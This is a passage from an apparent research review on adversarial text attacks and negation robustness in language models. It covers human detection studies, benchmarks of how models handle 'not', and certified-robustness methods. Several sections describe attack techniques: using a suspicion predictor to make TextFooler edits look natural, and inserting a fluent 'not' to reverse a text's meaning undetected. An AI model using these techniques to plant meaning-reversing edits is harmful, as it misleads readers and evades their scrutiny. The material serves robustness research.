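| BAE | 2.68 | 0.57 |

In Tonni and colleagues' study, readers found misspellings more suspicious than TextFooler's synonyms, even though people often make typos. BAE's sentences were the most suspicious in that study but among the least suspicious in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, where people suspected 50.6% of them and 61.5% of TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues don't know why the rankings differ.

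TextFooler's d′ of 0.15 is also far below the 1.07 in Morris and colleagues' earlier study, although both studies used sentences from the same collection of film reviews. One difference is that four out of five sentences in the later study were altered, compared with half in the earlier one, so readers may have come to accept odd wording as normal for these reviews.

General warnings about tampering may make readers more suspicious without making them better at spotting it. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told participants that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The average rating for altered sentences rose from 2.42 to 2.64, but the average for originals rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42, which matched the rating that unwarned participants had given altered sentences. The d′ for ratings of 4 and 5 fell from 0.34 to 0.16, although with only 151 ratings of originals the fall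 could be due to chance.

### Predicting what readers will suspect

Researchers have to ask people how suspicious a text seems because similarity scores don't predict it. Tonni and colleagues compared people's suspicion ratings with 11 scores for how closely an altered sentence matched its original, including BERTScore and BLEURT. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so no score accounted for more than about 2% of the variation in suspicion. This is partly because some of the scores hardly varied. BERTScore, for example, averaged between 0.984 and 0.986 for all four kinds of alteration. More basically, readers who have never seen the original can't react to how closely the altered sentence matches it.

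The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings. It averages the predictions of two models:

- A version of BERT that reads the sentence itself. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings.
- A model that uses 322 numbers describing the sentence, such as the share of altered words, the number of grammar errors, the output of programs that detect attacks, and a suspicion rating from GPT-4. Its correlation was 0.46.

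Together they reached a correlation of 0.515 with the ratings, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Since people often disagreed, no program could have predicted the ratings very accurately. The program did much better on originals and misspellings (0.50 and 0.49) than on sentences altered by BAE (0.15). It also requires as input the share of words an attack changed, which an attacker has but a reader or a website doesn't.

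GPT-4's ratings improved the predictions, but on their own they detected alterations better than they matched people's suspicions. GPT-4 made an understandable mistake when it gave a 4 to a genuine review whose writer expected viewers to be "yawning with admiration", because people don't usually yawn at things they admire.

An attacker can use such a program to make altered texts look more natural. Tonni and colleagues added a rule to TextFooler that rejected any alteration with a predicted suspicion rating above 2.5, and tested it on sentences where the ordinary attack had exceeded that limit. For each of 23 pairs, five people saw the ordinary and restricted versions and chose the one that looked human-written. The majority chose the restricted version in 18 pairs. The restricted versions had an average suspicion rating of 2.26, compared with 2.61 for the ordinary ones.

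The improvement is modest, since it only brings unusually bad sentences up to about the average for TextFooler. The test also didn't measure whether the new versions preserved the meaning. In one pair, the original described "skirmishes for power waged among victims and predators". TextFooler changed "skirmishes" to "intermingled", which makes no sense. The restricted attack produced "struggles for power realized with victims and predators", which all five people preferred. It reads better, but it suggests that the victims and predators are working together.

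### How close is "indistinguishable"?

Finding no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of altered and original texts doesn't show that people can't tell them apart, because a study with few ratings can easily miss a real difference. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for images by setting the largest difference that would still count as negligible.

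Their study collected 34,600 ratings from 346 participants, about nine times as many ratings as Tonni and colleagues. It covered six attacks that recolour images or rework them with image generators, rather than adding faint noise within a fixed limit. Papers on such attacks often describe the results as imperceptible. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

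Fazlija and colleagues chose a margin of 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of real images varied between samples in their first three experiments. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out both Δ < −0.2 and Δ > 0.2, where Δ is the average rating of real images minus the average for altered ones. In this kind of test, called an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that there is a meaningful difference, rather than no difference as in an ordinary test, and looks for evidence against that assumption. An attack therefore can't pass merely because the study was too small.

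All six attacks failed. The closest to passing averaged −0.52 for altered images and +0.59 for real ones, a gap of 1.11 points, more than five times the margin. The worst had a gap of 2.72. The researchers set the margin only after collecting the data for half of the attacks, but a somewhat different margin would have given the same result because the gaps were so large.

The same reasoning applies to text. Tonni and colleagues report that ratings of TextFooler's sentences fell just short of differing significantly from ratings of the originals. The gap was about 0.18 points on a scale with the same number of steps. That is below a margin of 0.2, but if we treat the ratings as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.30. The upper end exceeds the margin, so the attack would fail the equivalence test. The data therefore don't clearly show either that readers noticed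 a difference or that any difference was negligible. For all four kinds of alteration together, the gap was 0.37, with an interval of about 0.29 to 0.46, entirely outside the margin.

The 0.2 margin comes from ratings of images, so researchers who study text would need to justify their own. They would also have to decide whether an average is the right thing to test, because an attack could pass on average and still produce a few sentences that every reader rejects.

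*SCOOTER* found two other patterns that resemble the results for text. The attack that was easiest for people to spot fooled the image classifier 92% of the time, while the hardest to spot succeeded 8% of the time. In the text studies, the stricter attack was also harder to spot and less successful. People who saw the two most convincing kinds of altered image also rated real images lower, much as the warning about altered sentences made readers doubt the originals.

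### A fluent "not" could pass all of these tests

Morris and colleagues showed people the sentence "the film is hampered by its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters", and nine out of ten thought it was real. In TextFooler's version, the film "is restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", and seven out of ten people called this version computer-altered. It is clumsy but still sounds like a complaint.

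Suppose an attacker adds one word to the original: "The film is not hampered by its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters." The sentence is fluent and the opinion is believable, but the edit reverses the reviewer's verdict on these flaws. People who saw only this version would have little reason to suspect it more than the original. If they suspected both equally often, d′ would be 0 and accuracy on an even mix of the two would be 50%, so the edit would be perfectly hidden by the standard of these studies.

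The other measures would probably give the same result. The findings on clarity and on the number of altered words both suggest that a clear sentence with one added word would attract little suspicion. Readers who don't suspect a sentence don't look for the altered word. If they did, they would look for a word that seems out of place, and "not" fits. On a five-point scale, the average ratings for sentences with and without the added word could easily differ by no more than 0.2 points. A program that predicts suspicion from grammar errors and the share of altered words would also be unlikely to flag the sentence.

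None of these studies tested this prediction. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* told participants that a computer had replaced some words with others, so they had no reason to look for an insertion. Some added negatives would be easier to notice. "The film is not hampered by its brilliant script" is odd because nobody expects a brilliant script to hamper a film. A reversal may also conflict with the rest of the text, as in the radiology reports.

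In word-swapping attacks, the swaps that damage the meaning often make the wording strange too, and the suspicion this raises gives readers some protection. A fluent reversal lacks this warning sign. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) describes attacks that use such reversals, keeping most of a text's content but flipping its meaning to try to make a model give the same answer as before. Readers who see only the flipped version are more likely to believe it if its suspicion score is low.

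## Do models respond correctly when one word reverses the meaning?

Even when readers don't suspect that a "not" was added, the word is in the text that a language model processes. The model should change its answer if the word changes the correct answer, and keep it otherwise. In tests from 2026, models often failed to do this, although some of the tests also counted defensible answers as errors.

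### Two opposite errors

Suppose a model answers correctly about a text x, so that f(x) = O(x), where f gives the model's answer and O the true one. Someone then alters the text to x̃. The two errors that Jia and Liang contrast can then be written as follows:

- It is over-sensitive if f(x̃) ≠ f(x) although O(x̃) = O(x).
- It is over-stable if f(x̃) = f(x) although O(x̃) ≠ O(x).

A model judging whether a drug is safe might read "The drug is now safe for children". The model is over-sensitive if the misspelling "chidlren" makes it call the drug unsafe, and over-stable if it still calls the drug safe after "now" is changed to "not".

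In their work on balanced adversarial training, Chen and colleagues call inputs that expose the two errors "fickle" and "obstinate" adversarial examples. Other papers call them "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based". None of these names covers the case where a model changes its answer when it should but picks a wrong new one, which can happen whenever there are more than two possible answers.

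Most research on attacks has tested only for over-sensitivity. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), researchers typically assume that an attack preserves both the meaning and the label of the text, so a robust model should give the same answer as before. A model that never changed its answer after a small edit would get a perfect score on such a test.

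### Contrast sets

To find over-stability, researchers need edits that change the correct answer. The survey describes several such collections. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) had people rewrite film reviews and inference pairs to fit a different label while keeping most of the text. Gardner and colleagues (2020) relied on experts who knew which shortcuts each dataset allowed. A group of nearly identical texts with different correct answers is called a contrast set.

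Models learn two shortcuts that especially affect how they handle reversing edits. People who wrote contradictions for inference datasets often just negated the first sentence, so models learned to associate words like "no" and "never" with contradiction. Models also learned to treat two sentences that share many words as entailment or paraphrase. Given "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children", a model that relies on shared words will miss the contradiction. A model that relies on "not" will detect it, but may also report a contradiction between the first sentence and "The drug is not only safe for adults", where there is none. A good contrast set therefore needs some edits that contain "not" but don't create a contradiction.

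Pairs also make it harder to score well by always giving the same answer. If the correct answers in each pair are "yes" and "no", a model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual questions right but no whole pairs.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Recent tests use much larger numbers of such pairs, created automatically. The October 2026 paper *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, by Yoon, Lim and colleagues, uses 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation ("not", "n't", "never" or "by no means"). They come from six existing datasets on facts, logical puzzles and pictures. The researchers gave each model the two questions in a pair separately. If it answered the ordinary question correctly, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one.

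| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Answers changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% |

The models therefore repeated 37% to 71% of their correct answers when the edited question required a different answer. The figures for Llama and OLMo exclude the two picture datasets because these models accept only text. Results varied a lot by dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 74% of its answers on one set of questions about pictures but only 35% on a set of puzzles about invented worlds.

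When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind in 87% to 98% of cases, such as another city in place of Madrid, so the models weren't simply confused by the question. They were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, even though a model confident that Madrid is the capital has the information it needs to rule Madrid out.

### How a model arrives at another answer

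Yoon and colleagues then examined four of the open models to see what "not" changes inside them. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates over many layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, and units called neurons adjust the result. The answer forms at the last token of the question.

In Gemma 3-12B, "not" has little direct effect on that last token. It first affects tokens such as "the capital of", and its effect reaches the end of the question through them. The resulting change is similar for all kinds of questions. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the last token's numbers, the model went back to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. "Not" therefore seems to produce a general signal for a different answer, and later layers then select one in three ways:

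- Some attention heads pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens support for "Madrid".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons raise the scores of a few favoured cities, such as Paris.

A model's favoured answers depend little on which answer it has to avoid. Favouring Paris works for the question about Spain, but could cause trouble with "What is not the capital of France?" The results fit this explanation. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common answer to negated questions of that type.

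The same process occurs when the model fails, but more weakly. When the model handled a negation correctly, the share of one attention head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% in ordinary questions to 8.6%. When the model failed, that share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the change in the selected neurons changed the model's answer in about 41% of the failures.

The evidence for this account is strongest for the Gemma models. In Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting the average change restored the original answer in only 11.6% of cases, up from 1.1%. The researchers didn't examine the internal workings of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, which may work differently.

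### Training a stronger response to "not"

If the change is too weak, one remedy is to amplify it. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score. Yoon and colleagues' method computes a target score for each candidate:

target = s(ordinary) + β × [s(negated) − s(ordinary)].

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing score for the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the effect of the negation. The method picks the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original by a required margin, which is larger when the model was more confident.

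Suppose "Madrid" scores 9 and "Paris" scores 5 for the ordinary question. For the negated question they score 7 and 6, so the model still answers "Madrid". The negation lowers Madrid's score by 2 and raises Paris's by 1. Multiplying these changes by β gives targets of 9 − 2β for Madrid and 5 + β for Paris. If the required margin is half the original gap of 4, Paris has to lead by 2. Setting β = 2 achieves this, with Paris at 7 and Madrid at 5. The model then learns to match these targets, while a penalty discourages changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

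The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on one dataset and tested it on the other five, comparing their method with three standard ones. In the table, variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer.

| Training | Answers changed | New answers of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Amplified negation | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
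| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The standard methods changed more answers, but two of them often produced the wrong kind of answer, and supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock replies. The new method avoided both problems and lowered the average score on four general tests only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

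The training doesn't remove the preference for certain answers, though. When the original answer was also the most common answer under negation, the share of changed answers rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%. The training also rewards a different answer after every negation, so a model might wrongly change its answer in response to "not only". The test wouldn't detect this error because it contains no negations that should leave the answer unchanged.

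### Is this a fair test?

People rarely mean to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" If they mean to ask the ordinary question, without the "not", 10,000 times as often, and accidentally add "not" one time in 1,000, then about ten of every eleven people who type the negated question meant the ordinary one. With these invented numbers, "Madrid" would usually be the most helpful reply. Readers may reason the same way when they correct a writer's slip.

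Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove negated questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or no longer about the same thing, but told it not to reject a question for being unusual. It removed 17% of the negated questions. Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 240 questions, and all three agreed on whether the negation applied to the whole original claim in only 77% of cases. Much of the disagreement concerned "never", which can add a reference to time, as in "What is never the capital of India?" Some of the remaining questions may therefore be debatable.

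Typo correction can't explain all the results. Nobody types "by no means" by accident, and correcting typos wouldn't make a model more likely to repeat its answer when that answer was also its usual reply to negated questions. The study compares the models with theories of how people process negation, but not with people answering the same questions. The failures are therefore probably real, but the 37% to 71% range may overstate how often models would mishandle "not" in ordinary use.

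A similar problem affects yes-or-no questions. In July 2026, Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences like the one from "Savir must be at the party" to "Savir is probably at the party". They worded the question about each inference in several ways, including "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" In strict logic these two questions have the same answer, but accuracy averaged over all models was 52.3% for questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% for those with "not correct" or "not valid".

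Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can also be a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that…?" On this reading, "yes" means that the statement is correct. Since every answer is "yes" or "no", we can estimate how the models would score on this reading by subtracting their accuracy from 100%.

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid", strict reading | The same answers, read as a request for agreement |
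|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

A model that couldn't process "not" would score around 50%. These models score far below that when the question is read strictly. When it is read as a request for agreement, they score better than they do with "incorrect". They most likely read it as a request for agreement, as many people would.

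The study also found a more basic problem: many models favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question was. To measure this, Hasan and colleagues computed accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and where "no" is correct, and reported the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models did better than guessing. The best was Gemma 4 31B with 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.642. When the researchers left out the negated questions, only ten models beat 0.5, so much of the apparent trouble with negation comes from favouring one answer. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe immediate answers.

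The format of a test can greatly affect a model's score. Yanaka and Yamamoto asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to identify the scope of a negation, which is the set of words it applies to. The model was right 76% of the time when it had to copy out those words, 33% when it had to name the last of them, and never when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1.

People can also disagree about what "not" means when information is missing. If a hospital record doesn't list an allergy, one convention is to conclude that the patient doesn't have it, while another is to treat this as unknown. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested six models on problems where such conventions lead to different answers. When the instructions didn't specify a convention, two frontier models used the same one, giving a definite answer if the rules supported only one answer and otherwise saying that it could not be determined.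 Models can thus interpret "not" consistently and still fail a test based on another convention.

These studies cover capable models from several companies, but not the strongest ones available at the end of 2026. They don't show how often the strongest models make the same mistakes, especially when those models can reason before answering.

### "Should" and "should not"

Two audits from 2026 tested whether a negation changes a model's moral verdicts. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and they made 30 attempts at each version.

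Agreeing with the first proposal supports the robbery, and agreeing with the second opposes it, so Elkins and Chun converted the answers to a common scale:

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 1 | 0 |
| He should not rob the store | 0 | 1 |

The average on this scale is meant to show how often a model endorses the action, so it should be about the same for both proposals if the model's view doesn't depend on the wording. When the proposal contained "not", the average rose from 24% to 77% for four small open-weight models and from 25% to 34% for eight US commercial models, but fell from 37% to 21% for four Chinese commercial models.

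Taken literally, the small models endorsed an action three times as often when the proposal said not to do it. The original answers suggest something less strange:

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | 24% | 23% |
| US commercial | 25% | 66% |
| Chinese | 37% | 79% |

The small models rejected both proposals about three quarters of the time. They may have ignored "not" or tended to answer "disagree". Either way, the scale converts a rejection of "should not" into an endorsement, which produces the 77% figure.

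The scale also has a logical weakness. "Should" and "should not" are contraries, so someone who thinks an action is optional can consistently reject both. That person would score 0 on one proposal and 1 on the other, the largest possible difference. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but found that it rarely mattered. Two trained annotators read 198 responses and judged that only one called the action permissible but not required.

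A larger problem was that the annotators judged 39 of the 102 responses the scale counted as endorsements not to really endorse the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed it. One possible cause is that the instructions never stated what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with. For example, answering "disagree" to "should not rob the store" may express disagreement with robbery. Based on the annotators' judgments, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", so the large apparent rise disappears.

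In 13% of the responses, the verdict contradicted the explanation. The rate was 32% for the small models and 3% to 5% for the commercial ones. The required format put the verdict before the explanation, which may have made such contradictions more likely. Across four wordings, the endorsement score varied by 20 percentage points for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and by 47 for the version that doesn't, although two of those wordings changed more than a "not".

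*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), the companion audit, used the same kind of scale on 23 models and 39,975 decisions. Endorsement varied by an average of 52 percentage points across the four wordings, and small open-weight models varied about 2.2 times as much as commercial ones. The paper treats disagreeing with "should not" as logically equivalent to agreeing with "should", so the same objections apply. The two audits are good evidence that verdicts can depend on wording, but poor evidence of how often a model actually reverses its moral view.

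### Why a fixed distance can't follow meaning

One way to prevent over-sensitivity is to make a model give the same answer to every text within some distance r of the original. But when a reversing edit is closer to the original than a harmless one, any r large enough to include the harmless edit also includes the reversal, so the model gives the same answer to a sentence with the opposite meaning. In the earlier example, "The drug is now safe for children", changing "now" to "not" took 1 character edit, while the full paraphrase took 23.

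Consider a model that has to decide whether the text calls the drug safe, and whose answer is constant within r character edits of the original:

- If r is less than 1, the guarantee covers no altered text at all.
- If r is from 1 to 22, it covers the reversal but not the paraphrase.
- If r is 23 or more, it covers both.

In the last two cases the model gives the same answer to "now safe" and "not safe", so it must be wrong about one of them. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the error follows from the guarantee. Chen and colleagues write the general condition as dist(x, x_f) > dist(x, x_o), where x_f is a harmless alteration and x_o is one that changes the correct answer. They take the idea from Tramèr and colleagues' work on images.

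No useful model can be guaranteed to keep its answer after any single edit to any text. A series of single edits can turn any text into any other, so if no single edit ever changed the model's answer, the model would give every text the same answer. Practical guarantees therefore use a different radius for each text, and for some texts the radius is zero.

### What a robustness guarantee promises

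CERT-ED, the 2024 method by Huang and colleagues, gives guarantees of this kind for edits to whole words. It makes many copies of a text, deletes most of the words in each at random, classifies what is left, and returns the most common label. An altered word remains in few of the copies, so it can affect only a few of their labels.

Suppose the method deletes each word with probability p = 0.9. One altered word then appears in about 10% of the copies. With r altered words, the share of copies that contain at least one of them is 1 − pʳ. In the worst case, the winning label loses that share of the votes and the runner-up gains it. The answer is therefore safe as long as

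lead ≥ 2(1 − pʳ),

where the lead is the difference between their shares of the vote. If the vote is 70% to 30%, the lead is 0.4. Two altered words can reduce it by at most 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38, so the answer stands, but three can reduce it by 0.54. The guaranteed radius is therefore two words. In practice, the program estimates the votes from a few thousand copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

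The calculation uses only the votes and the number of edits. Edits can be insertions, deletions or replacements, so a radius of two words includes adding "not" or replacing "good" with "bad". If such an edit changes the correct label, the method guarantees a wrong answer.

How much this matters depends on the task:

| Task | Accuracy without CERT-ED | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius in words |
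|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Topic of short news stories | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Spam detection | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Satirical or genuine news | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Accuracy dropped most for film reviews, where one word such as "not" can decide the label and the method usually deletes that word. A spam email with one reversed sentence is usually still spam, so a guarantee of six words does little harm to spam detection.

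Some methods offer narrower guarantees. RanMASK's guarantee covers replacing a limited number of words with any other words. SAFER's guarantee covers only replacements from a list of supposed synonyms for each word. The table shows which edits to "The drug is now safe for children" each guarantee would cover if it allowed one changed word.

| Edit | CERT-ED | RanMASK | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed synonym for "drug" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
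| "children" → "chidlren" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "now" → "not" | Yes | Yes | No, unless the list is wrong |
| "not" inserted | Yes | No | No |

For the last two edits, "no" is the better result, because the model can still change its answer. The synonym guarantee defines allowed edits by meaning, which avoids the clash between distance and meaning, but it depends on the quality of its synonym list. It also does not protect against harmless insertions. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can get around any guarantee limited to replacements by inserting a single word.

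A model may fail to change its answer even when it is allowed to. Training it to ignore synonym swaps could make it less responsive to other small edits, including those that reverse the meaning.

### Training on edits that do change the answer

Chen and colleagues tested this possibility in 2022 with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They trained both with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with listed synonyms while keeping the label. They then ran two attacks on the models. One could replace any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The other could replace one word with an antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer.

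On natural language inference, SAFER training cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT from 36% to 11% but raised the antonym attack's from 56% to 63%. Against RoBERTa, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% to 10%, while the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%. The models had become less over-sensitive but more over-stable. In one example of over-stability, an attack on a BERT model that detects duplicate questions changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" The model still labelled it a duplicate of a question about the main difference, with 97.6% confidence.

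To counter this, the researchers trained models on both kinds of edit. Their method compares the model's internal vectors for the original text, a version with synonyms and a version with an antonym. With d as the distance between two vectors, it adds a penalty of

max(0, d(original, synonym) + m − d(original, antonym)).

The penalty is zero once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least a margin m. Unlike a fixed edit distance, this distance can change during training, so the model can learn to put reversals farther from the original than harmless edits.

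The table gives attack success rates for BERT on two tasks, averaged over several training runs. A2T is another method that trains only on harmless edits.

| Training | Inference: synonym attack | Inference: antonym attack | Duplicate questions: synonym attack | Duplicate questions: antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
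| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Both kinds of edit | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Training on both kinds of edit lowered both attack success rates compared with normal training, and accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed. It protected against synonym attacks much less than SAFER did, so some of the trade-off remained.

The A2T results show that robust training doesn't always make models over-stable. A2T made synonym attacks less successful on both tasks, while the success rate of antonym attacks barely changed on one task and fell on the other. SAFER's guarantee covers every combination of listed synonyms, which may explain why it caused more over-stability than A2T.

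The researchers didn't have people check whether each antonym swap changed the correct answer. They excluded pairs whose label was unlikely to change, but some of the remaining swaps probably left it the same. A correct answer to those is counted as a failure in the success rates. For example, one attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in a sentence about driving, which changes who is driving but doesn't necessarily contradict the original.

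The researchers also tested SAFER models on sentences with an added or removed negation, such as "I can do it" and "I can't do it". As synonym attacks succeeded less often, negation attacks succeeded more often on duplicate questions, but the researchers found no significant trade-off on inference. One possible reason is that the inference data already links negative words with contradiction, so a model could respond to "not" without working out what it applied to. The balanced method was trained and tested on antonym swaps, so its gains may not carry over to an inserted "not".
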